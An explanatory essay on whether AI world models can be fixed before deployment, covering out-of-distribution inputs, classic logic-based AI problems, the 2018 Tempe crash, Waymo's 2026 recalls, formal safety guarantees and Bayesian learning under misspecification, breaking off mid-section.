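# World Models Fixed in Advance and Inputs Nobody Anticipated

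## What a world model is and what can be fixed in advance

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a representation of an environment that a system can use to work out what is probably true now and what will probably happen next. A chess program's world model is the rules of chess. A warehouse robot's is its floor plan and the formulas for how its wheels respond to commands. The idea is older than the field. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry working models of reality in their heads and use them to try out actions before taking them. Designers can write a world model by hand or train one from data. Either way, the model is usually fixed before the system goes into service, which raises the question of whether it can ever provide for everything the system will meet, and what happens when it does not.

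### States, transitions and observations

Researchers still disagree about how to define "world model." *WorldFoundry* (2026), a paper on shared infrastructure for world models, describes the lack of a precise, common definition as a basic obstacle to progress. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) found that people in different subfields apply the term to very different systems.

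Most definitions of a world model include a set of states, a transition rule and an observation rule. Each state is a possible way for the environment to be. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the system's action. The observation rule gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) writes the two rules as p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) and p(oₜ | sₜ), where s is the state, a the action, o the observation and t the time step. It adds a rule for rewards, which matters for choosing actions but reflects the designers' goals more than the environment.

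The observation rule matters because sensors reveal only part of the state. A camera, for example, does not show how heavy a closed box is. The system therefore has to use the rule to infer which states would make a reading likely, and it can only infer states that are in the model's set.

A world model is distinct from the world it represents. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner, distinguishing the real living room, the camera image, and the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. Only the floor plan belongs to the model. (Their definition covers only states and leaves actions to later work.) The floor plan omits nearly everything about the living room, but that is not a defect in itself. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, state that a world model is neither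 a perfect simulator nor a complete inventory of reality, and that its value depends on capturing what matters for prediction and control. A "complete" world model is therefore best understood as one that is complete for a purpose.

Suppose, for example, that a household robot carries boxes from the front door to the kitchen. Each state in its world model records the hour, the robot's position, the weight of its load and the position of every object. An object is a wall, a piece of furniture, a box or a person. The model's transition rule includes a formula for stopping distance, and its observation rule assumes that light travels straight from an object to the camera.

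### Vocabulary, hypothesis class and parameters

"Fixed in advance" can refer to at least three parts of a world model, and arguments about it often go wrong because each side means a different part.

The vocabulary is the full list of variables and categories the model can use to describe anything. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, call such a specification an ontology and say it logically comes before the data, because without it data are only sequences of bits. Their example is a robot that treats every physical object as an obstacle. If its designers want it to tell people from chairs and coffee mugs, they have to expand the ontology and then gather different data, because the old data don't contain those distinctions.

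The hypothesis class is the set of functions or probability models from which a learning method can choose. For stopping distance, the household robot's engineers might allow only straight lines, d = a + b·m, with m the load in kilograms. A straight line is correct as long as the braking force is constant, because a robot of mass M, moving at speed v and braking with force F, stops in v²(M + m)/(2F), which is linear in m. A class is well-specified if it contains the process that produces the data. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, call it misspecified when none of its members adequately describes that process. If a heavy load presses the chassis down onto the carpet, friction adds to the braking and no straight line is correct any longer.

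The fitted parameters are the values of a and b. For a 20-kilogram robot that brakes from half a metre per second with a force of 10 newtons, a is 0.25 metres and b is 0.0125 metres per kilogram. Training on real stops would give values near these.

A system can have one of these parts fixed and another open. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent for CartPole, a standard control problem in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The agent simulates each possible push using a few parameters, such as gravity, the masses, the length of the pole and the force of a push. The non-adaptive version never changes these parameters. An adaptive version would re-estimate them from what it observes but keep the same variables and equations of motion, so only the parameters would be open.

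*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) has a language model write the transition and observation rules as program code and rewrite them when their predictions fail. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the formal name for a set-up with hidden states, actions, observations and rewards.) The language model is instructed not to create new classes, or types of object, so the rules can change but the set of object types stays fixed.

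Opening the vocabulary is harder, because ordinary probability theory starts from a given list of possibilities. Theorists call the growth of this list "growing awareness". One proposal for how beliefs should then change, reverse Bayesianism, holds that a discovery should leave the relative probabilities of the old possibilities alone. If someone thought rain was twice as likely as snow before learning of hail, they should still think so afterwards. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) allows beliefs to change more than this, because whoever makes a discovery also learns something about their own earlier unawareness. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) distinguishes adding states that had no description before from refining events that already had one. For the household robot, splitting "furniture" into chairs and tables would be a refinement.

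A vocabulary that can grow still limits what an agent can represent. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues built an agent that adds new facts and categories as it works, but they describe its repertoire of representations as a hard limit on the novelties it can capture.

### What the training data cover

When a model is learned from data, the situations it provides for depend on where the data came from. The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the training examples, which is roughly how often each kind of situation occurs in the process the engineers recorded. Its support is the region of inputs that have positive probability.

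Support and coverage are different. Suppose somebody walks through the hallway at three in the morning on one night in a thousand, and the engineers record 90 nights. The walk is inside the support, but even if the sample is perfectly fair, the chance that the recordings contain no such night is 0.999 to the power of 90, or about 91%.

Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from another. Training picks parameters that make the average error on the training examples small. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the usual justification for this, which is that with enough examples, this average approaches the average error on new inputs, provided that the new inputs come from the same distribution. Without that condition, a low training error guarantees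 nothing about errors in use.

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is ambiguous. Tamang and colleagues distinguish a change in the inputs alone (a classifier trained on dogs sitting on grass receives a dog in a raincoat) from a change in what the inputs mean (a classifier trained on dogs and cats receives a fox). Most work on detecting OOD inputs concerns the second kind, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, warn that the ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

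Trained models also differ in what they represent. A supervised model is a function from inputs to outputs, fitted to examples of correct pairs, such as a load and its stopping distance or a camera image and its object label. A generative model approximates the distribution of the data themselves, so it can give the probability of a whole camera image, produce a new image, or continue a video. If the engineers give the household robot an ordinary supervised classifier with four labels, the classifier assigns one or more of those labels to every image, however odd, whereas a generative model at least assigns the image a probability.

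A set of states with its transition and observation rules is already a generative model, because given a starting state and a choice of actions, it determines a distribution over sequences of observations. A supervised model may or may not use states. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model for supervised models as a set of states plus a map from inputs to states, and treats it as a restriction that allows only functions whose output depends on the state alone.

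### A strange hour, a heavy box and a mirror

An unanticipated input is one that the model does not adequately provide for. Such inputs vary widely in severity, so it helps to sort them into grades.

The mildest case is a rare event, such as the robot's camera picking up a person in the hallway at three in the morning. The model's vocabulary has terms for all of this, and each value is within its normal range, so any problem is in the parameters. If the engineers estimated probabilities by counting and never recorded this state, its prior probability is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies that prior by how well the state explains the reading, so the probability stays zero whatever the camera shows. The engineers can easily fix this by recording more nights or by giving unseen states a small prior probability.

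An out-of-range value is more serious. The engineers trained the robot on loads of up to 10 kilograms, and today's box weighs 30. The vocabulary can express "30 kilograms", and the formula returns a stopping distance of 0.625 metres. That figure is right only if the straight line still holds at 30 kilograms. The training data can't show whether it does, because many curves match the line up to 10 kilograms and depart from it afterwards. Which curve the method produces depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to produce some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. New combinations belong in the same grade. For example, the robot may have carried heavy boxes on bare floors and light ones on rugs, but never a heavy box on a rug.

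Then the owner hangs a large mirror at the end of the hallway. The camera image now shows a hallway twice as long, with a robot-shaped object coming the other way. The model has no way to represent reflections, so inference from the image returns the best available state, perhaps an open passage with a moving piece of furniture in it. More data won't fix this, because no state in the set represents the far half of the hallway as an image of the near half, whatever values the parameters take. Somebody has to add reflections to the model and change the observation rule, since light no longer travels straight from the object to the camera.

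This last grade, a new kind of thing, matches the definition of novelty in *RAPid-Learn* (2022), which covers entities, states, relations or operators that do not appear in the agent's existing knowledge of its domain. Goel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds the bridge on its route closed and has no concept of a car ferry.

The grades are relative to the model. Goel and colleagues point out that a mass spectrometer is novel to the patient but familiar to the doctor. Similarly, a model whose vocabulary consists of raw pixel values can describe any picture the camera can take, so a mirror is merely a new combination of pixels to it. It is still uncertain whether the model's hypothesis class and training lead to correct predictions about the mirror. This matters a good deal for modern systems, because their designers seldom write down a list of object types.

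Not every novelty does harm. Boult and colleagues call a novelty "managed" when it has little effect on performance. For example, a mirror in a room the robot never enters causes it no problems.

### Three versions of the claim

People who defend models fixed in advance may be defending any of three claims.

The strong form is that designers, or a training run, can settle a complete model before use: the vocabulary has a term for every difference that matters to the task, and the rules give probabilities close to the right ones. Goel and colleagues regard something near this as the traditional assumption of AI research, which has mostly dealt with "closed worlds" where all task-relevant concepts are known beforehand. Completeness has to mean more than having a label for every observation, because that is easy to arrange. Prijatelj and colleagues do it by adding a symbol, "?", for observations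 outside the known categories, but labeling the thing in the mirror "?" doesn't predict what it will do next.

If a serious candidate model cannot describe even one task-relevant thing, that counts against the strong form. Evidence in its favour is much harder to get. Boult and colleagues argue that any procedure that generates novelties from defined worlds and a list of transformations is itself a closed world. If they are right, passing its designers' tests shows only that a model covers what the designers thought of. Long, open-ended use in which nobody ever had to add a category would be better evidence.

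*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2025) contrasts two hypotheses that bear on this dispute. The platonic representation hypothesis is that deep networks will continue to converge on a shared statistical model of reality, while the big world hypothesis is that the world will always be too large and complex to model accurately. Convergence would only partly support the strong form, since many networks could converge on the same incomplete model.

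The moderate form of the claim is that a model good enough for a bounded domain can be settled before use. Poole and Mackworth's example, in the same textbook, is a robot that paints identical parts in a car factory. The robot needs a great deal of work at design time and very little computation afterwards. It would not detect a different sort of part, and somebody would have to reprogram it to paint that part. The factory keeps the domain bounded by delivering only the right parts.

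*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) formally defines such a boundary for a decision-maker with limited memory. In a small world, memory grows faster than the complexity of the environment, and the best achievable loss falls to zero. In a big world, memory grows no faster than complexity, and under a further assumption performance eventually gets worse. The result concerns learning, so it does not by itself show that a frozen model is good enough in a small world, but it defines "bounded" without relying on hindsight.

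The moderate form of the claim gains support when somebody draws the boundary beforehand, something in the environment enforces it, and errors inside it stay tolerably rare over long use. Repeated harmful surprises in a domain that everyone took for bounded count against the claim. If its defenders answer each failure by redrawing the boundary to exclude it, the claim can no longer be tested.

The weak form is that a fixed model is a useful start, which somebody or the system itself must then revise. This is compatible with the moderate form, because some settings, such as a paint shop, can be bounded, while others, such as a home, are not. The Shanghai team supports the weak form on the grounds that physical systems keep changing and that the most important events, such as safety-critical failures, may never appear in static training data. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded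 Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) argues that an agent has less capacity than its environment because it is part of that environment, so it may be unable to hold the best fixed solution and should keep adapting an approximate one.

The natural test is to compare a system that continues to learn with a frozen copy of itself, over a long period and with equal resources. If the frozen copy performs as well, revision was unnecessary. The weak form also fails if the prior model is no help. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and co-author of the big world hypothesis, comes close to that position. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, Sutton objects that the knowledge in current models is set at design time, and proposes an architecture called Oak, in which a general-purpose agent starts with no specific knowledge and learns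 from experience.

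## World models written down by designers

In the early decades of AI, a world model was usually a set of sentences in formal logic. Programmers typed in the sentences, and a program drew conclusions from them. The great advantage of this method is that anyone can read the model and see what it covers. Writing models this way also made researchers notice how much a description of even a simple situation leaves out. They named these gaps, which turn up in driverless cars half a century later.

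### Unstated facts, unchanged facts and unlisted conditions

An airline's database lists its direct flights. If a customer asks for one from Oslo to Lima and the database has no such entry, the program tells the customer that there is none. This doesn't follow in strict logic, because the truth of a missing statement is unknown. The program relies on the closed-world assumption, set out by the logician Raymond Reiter in 1978, that whatever the database neither contains nor implies is false. Without it, the airline would also have to record which pairs of airports have no direct flight, and 200 airports form 39,800 ordered pairs.

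The assumption is safe here because the airline decides which flights exist. The household robot from the previous section does not control what is in the hallway. If its map shows nothing between the front door and the kitchen, and it concludes that the way is clear, it could be wrong because the hallway may have changed since the map was last updated.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered the frame problem in 1969, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, when they tried to prove that one person can get into conversation with another by telephone. In their notation, each action leads from one situation to the next. A caller who has a telephone looks up a number, which leads to a situation in which the caller knows the number. The caller must then dial, but the logic gives no way to conclude that the caller still has a telephone, because the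 rule for looking up numbers covers only what looking up changes. McCarthy and Hayes had to add a statement that people who have a telephone still have it after consulting the directory. With n actions and m facts that can vary, a designer may need up to m × n such statements. For 50 actions and 200 facts that is 10,000, nearly all of them about facts that the action leaves unchanged.

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 that the obvious repair, a general rule that facts stay the same unless something changes them, is harder to state than it looks. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a victim. A program that assumes as little unexplained change as possible finds two acceptable outcomes. In one, the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. In the other, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim lives. Each outcome contains one exception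 to the rule, so minimizing exceptions doesn't single out the sensible one.

Reiter's solution, published in 1991, was to write one statement for each fact F:

F holds after an action if and only if the action makes F true, or F held before and the action does not make it false.

The designer lists the actions that make a fact F true and the actions that make it false, and no longer needs thousands of statements about what each action leaves unchanged. This largely settles the technical problem for well-understood domains, but it assumes that the lists of causes are complete, which is a closed-world assumption about change. If somebody unplugs the telephone and the designer didn't list unplugging, the program will keep treating the telephone as connected.

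The qualification problem concerns the conditions under which an action succeeds. McCarthy and Hayes noticed it in the same telephone example. The page with the number may be missing, the caller may be blind, the telephone system may be out of order, and a reader can keep adding difficulties indefinitely. McCarthy later gave the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. His remedy, circumscription, has the program assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the information it has. This makes the rule usable, but the action can still fail because of an obstacle that nobody listed.

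### Writing down common sense

One response to missing statements in a written model is to write more of them. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and later continued it at a company, Cycorp. The expert systems of the time did well within a specialty but made absurd mistakes just outside it. Lenat thought this was because they had no general knowledge to fall back on. Cyc's staff therefore set out to write down, in logic, what encyclopedia writers assume their readers already know, such as that dead people stay dead and that nobody can be in two places at once.

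The staff soon gave up on making the whole collection consistent. They divided it into "microtheories", each internally consistent, so that vampires could exist in a microtheory about fiction but not in one about biology.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. In a critical history of the project from 2025, Yuxi Liu put the eventual total at about 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat also expected that Cyc would eventually be able to learn mostly by reading, but it never could.

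Cycorp found paying customers, and Lenat continued to defend the approach. In a 2023 paper, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Cyc could trace each conclusion back to its premises, which language models could not do reliably, and that future systems should combine the two. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called the project a catastrophic failure. In 2015, Ernest Davis and Marcus made the more useful complaint that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and could not do.

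The number of rules in Cyc grew to more than a hundred times the original estimate, and its makers never reported that new situations had stopped requiring new rules. This doesn't show that a complete vocabulary of common sense is impossible.

### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that "the world is its own best model". He reasoned that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot should sense it often and store as little as possible. Brooks built robots in layers, each connecting sensing directly to action. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a further one sent it towards distant places. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected empty drink cans from offices while keeping almost nothing in memory for more than a few seconds.

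Such a robot has no frame problem, because it keeps no list of facts that could go out of date. It would also cope better than the household robot with the mirror in the hallway, because it would touch the glass and turn away without needing a concept of reflection.

The usual reply is that the world is a poor model of whatever is out of sight or has not happened yet. David Kirsh argued in 1991 that Brooks's methods suit tasks in which the present scene contains all the necessary information, and that much of human activity is not like that. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio later described problems about absent or merely possible things as "representation-hungry". The household robot carrying 30 kilograms faces such a problem, because it has to know its stopping distance before somebody steps into the hallway, and sensing the world more often won't supply a distance it has never measured. Commercial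 robots have also moved toward stored models. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, sold vacuum cleaners that bounced around rooms without a map, and in 2015 it began to sell ones that build a map.

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) made the broader case for explicit models. Like Craik, Marcus held that people act by consulting an internal model, a constantly updated record of which things exist and how they are related. Video games keep a similar record. Marcus claimed that systems without detailed, structured models of this kind would never be reliable in circumstances that differed from their training data.

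One piece of evidence came from the language model GPT-2, which wrote that clothes left at the dry cleaner's were "at my mom's house". Another came from a small neural network that learned to copy binary numbers. All its training examples were even numbers, which end in 0, so when it received 1111, it typically returned 1110. A person sees at once that the last digit should be copied like the others.

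Marcus also responded to Richard Sutton's view that general methods with more computation beat built-in human knowledge. He argued that Sutton's examples, such as Go and speech recognition, come from closed domains, whereas common sense is open-ended.

The GPT-2 evidence is out of date. Later language models easily answer questions about dry cleaning, though nobody wrote a model of dry cleaning for them. Whether they have learned something equivalent is discussed in a later section. The case for models that a system updates as it goes is stronger than the case for models that designers write, and Marcus accepts that internal models may be incomplete or inaccurate. This leaves open what happens when a system with an explicit list of objects, types and expected movements meets something its designers left out.

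### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data.

The software sorted every detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. When the software changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions. It gave no goal to "other" objects, which it treated as stationary, or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could extrapolate those pedestrians' movement from their speed, but only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians, and it never classified the woman as one.

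| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
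| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds before impact that was no longer possible. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. Even without the pause, it was probably too late to stop, since braking from 43 miles per hour at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared takes about 27 metres, and the car had about 22 metres left. The design also ruled out hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision. So when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

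The world model was one of several failures behind the crash. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while streaming a television show on a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, might have done the same.

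The model's vocabulary contained both pedestrians and bicycles, but the woman in the crash was a new combination of the two, in a place where the model did not predict that either would cross. The transition rule was incomplete. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

The loss of tracking history resembles the frame problem. Giving an object a new label does not change where it has been, just as a caller still has a telephone after looking up a number, but the software did not carry the object's past positions over to the new label. It made a similar error with "other" objects, treating them as stationary because they had no known goal.

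Uber's staff knew about jaywalkers, but its software made no allowance for them. Its test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, operators reported meeting pedestrians who crossed mid-block, and their training covered the hazard. After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for jaywalking and to keep an object's history when its class changes. When Uber replayed the sensor data through a revised version, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The replay is good evidence that the repair works for this crash, but it provides little evidence about other situations the designers left out, because the engineers already knew what they were looking for.

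### Closed lanes on the freeway

Driverless cars have improved a lot since 2018, and much more of their software is now learned, but similar omissions still occur. In spring 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) reported one case near Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, in which cars passed signs warning of ramp closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles.

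NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, attributes the failure to Waymo's cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The failure belongs with the new combinations of known things, because the cars had met cones, signs and closed lanes on city streets for years but badly handled a closed lane at freeway speed with other hazards competing for priority. If a car recognised the zone and entered it anyway, though, its model of the scene was adequate and the fault lay in how it prioritised hazards.

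The repair did not solve the problem. Waymo resumed freeway service in the summer, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts 11 further closed-lane incidents in the company's filings between 1 October and 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips across the United States. None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and Waymo says its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The record is therefore compatible with the claim that a model can be good enough for a bounded domain. But freeways were inside Waymo's domain in the summer and outside it by late November, which counts against the view that the boundary is easy to draw in advance.

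A second Waymo recall on the same day was closer to the telephone example. As AutoSpies describes the filing, an officer directing traffic at an intersection on 8 May signalled a robotaxi to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. An officer's instruction to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight, but a car can act on that only if it keeps a record of what it no longer sees.

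### Proofs that depend on a world model

Some researchers in AI safety want a written world model because its assumptions can be inspected. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that high-stakes AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. They argue that testing cannot replace this, because testers can miss serious failures and test results hold only for conditions similar to the test. Without a world model, a verifier can check only the outputs themselves, and most harms depend on what those outputs lead to.

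The world model has to predict the consequences of each possible output in enough detail to express the specification, and it has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. It should also represent both ordinary probabilistic uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that cannot be given probabilities. Engineers can write such a model by hand for aircraft controllers. For systems that deal with people or economies, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machine learning will have to produce much of the model, for example by having language models write probabilistic programs that human experts then audit. Their most ambitious option is a model proven to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

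A proof relative to such a model shows that the system meets the specification if the model is right. This is valuable because the proof covers every case in the model, not just the cases somebody tried, but it does not show that the model is right. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof for n steps will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

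Suppose ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps a second. After an hour the guarantee is about 96%, and after a day it is about 42%. These are lower bounds, and the real system may do much better. The greater difficulty is that ε has to come from outside the proof, and nobody knows its value for unanticipated inputs.

The paper itself mentions a case in which the condition failed. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were sound, but they covered the software, and the model left those properties out.

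Critics doubt that any model can meet the condition outside narrow settings. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson objected that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the world, and that nobody can collect the detailed data about bodies, buildings and people that a realistic model would need. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the general objection and offered three answers.

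Their first answer is that the model can include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. This works for doubts that somebody can express in the model's vocabulary. (How probability theory copes when every hypothesis on the list is wrong is the subject of the next section.)

They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The argument is clever but proves less than they need, because such a system's model only has to be accurate along the path of its own plan, while a guarantee needs a model that covers every relevant path. Humans might also be unable to audit the dangerous system's model.

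Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and probably their best argument. A regulator could have read "pedestrians away from crosswalks have no goal" and objected. But designers can only write down the assumptions they thought of. Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016) made a similar point in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, when considering how investigators could establish why a cleaning robot broke a vase. They called everything that nobody knew or considered "background", and concluded that world models must be open to extension because the first version will probably miss relevant laws.

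The proposal also contains practical measures against omissions, which help more than the general arguments. One is to make the model conservative by having it allow a set of behaviours rather than predict what a person will do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe under each of them. In Tempe, a model that let any object near the road move in any direction at walking speed would have covered the woman with the bicycle, however the system labelled her and even if nobody had thought of jaywalking.

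Planning for every behaviour in the set makes the car cautious. At 44 miles per hour and with Uber's braking limit, a car needs about 28 metres to stop. At that speed it covers 28 metres in 1.4 seconds, and a person walking briskly at 2 metres a second covers nearly 3 metres in the same time. The car would therefore have to slow down for anybody standing within about 3 metres of its lane, which on many streets means everybody on the pavement. Designers will be tempted to remove unlikely behaviours from the set, and each removal adds an assumption.

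Designers can also limit the domain. The paper's design for a driverless car has a full specification for listed scenarios and a smaller core of safety requirements for everything else. Some of its other suggestions avoid the open world almost entirely, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

The last measure is to compare observations with the model while the system runs and hand over to a simpler backup when they contradict it. The backup is essential because switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe. This measure helps only if the mismatch shows up early enough, a problem a later section discusses. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of the object for several seconds, which a monitor might have treated as a warning. The hallway mirror is harder to detect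 because what the camera sees fits an open passage until the robot reaches the glass.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed-safety proposal, set it up. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

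That plan has changed a good deal. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in an interview published by ARIA (2025) that many of the necessary capabilities now seemed likely to arrive soon without the programme's help. *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that the new director, Nora Ammann, published in May 2026, reports that £18 million moved to tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and is due to end in late 2027.

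Ammann wants a common mathematical language in which AI agents and human experts can jointly describe software, machines, random environments and neural networks, with both kinds of uncertainty. The language would give many vocabularies a shared grammar, but people would still have to decide what to describe. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which humans will have to audit. The plan also includes checking at run time whether incoming observations fit the model.

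The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware is correct. In an earlier US military research programme, formally verified components on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

Software is also a sensible place to start because it is closer to a closed world than almost anything else. People wrote the rules of the programming language, and a program can do only what those rules and the hardware allow. Energy grids, transport and medical devices are planned for later, once the tools have matured. For climate science and epidemiology, where even the causal structure is uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim to show that a model is consistent rather than correct.

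## Learning when no hypothesis is true

Designers who are unsure which description of the world is right can write down several and use observations to choose among them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something like this when they say that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. The standard method is Bayesian learning, which has strong guarantees when one of the descriptions is true. But the learner usually becomes confident in one description even if all of them are false.

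### Bayes' rule over a fixed class

A Bayesian learner starts with a hypothesis class and gives each hypothesis h a prior probability. After seeing some data, it computes a posterior probability for each:

P(h | data) = P(h) × P(data | h) / P(data)

Here P(data) is the sum of P(h′) × P(data | h′) over every hypothesis h′ in the class. Dividing by this sum makes the posterior probabilities add up to one, so the learner splits all of its belief among these hypotheses even if they all fit the data badly.

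When the class is well-specified, the posterior normally concentrates on the true hypothesis as data accumulate. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describe two theorems behind this. Joseph Doob's guarantees convergence except on a set of hypotheses with zero prior probability, so it does not help if the truth is in that set. Lorraine Schwartz's, from 1965, covers that case by adding two conditions: the prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, and it must be possible to distinguish the truth from its rivals with enough data.

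When a hypothesis class is misspecified, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth. If q(x) is the true probability of outcome x and p(x) is its probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is the sum over all outcomes of q(x) × ln(q(x)/p(x)). It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

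Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even when no hypothesis is true. The logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses is a sum with one term per observation, and by the law of large numbers the average term approaches the difference between their divergences. The log-odds in favor of the closer hypothesis therefore grow in proportion to the amount of data, and the odds grow exponentially. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the result to much richer classes of hypotheses in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006).

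### Two false hypotheses about a fair coin

Suppose a learner studies a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.3 and that it is 0.8. Their divergences from the truth are:

- for 0.3: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087 nats per toss
- for 0.8: 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223 nats per toss

Each toss therefore moves the log-odds towards 0.3 by 0.136 on average. If the learner starts with even odds, the expected log-odds after 100 tosses are 13.6, or about 800,000 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. But in about one run in ten, the coin lands heads at least 57 times, which puts 0.8 ahead. After 1,000 tosses the expected log-odds are 136, or roughly 10⁵⁹ to 1, and 0.8 is very unlikely to be ahead.

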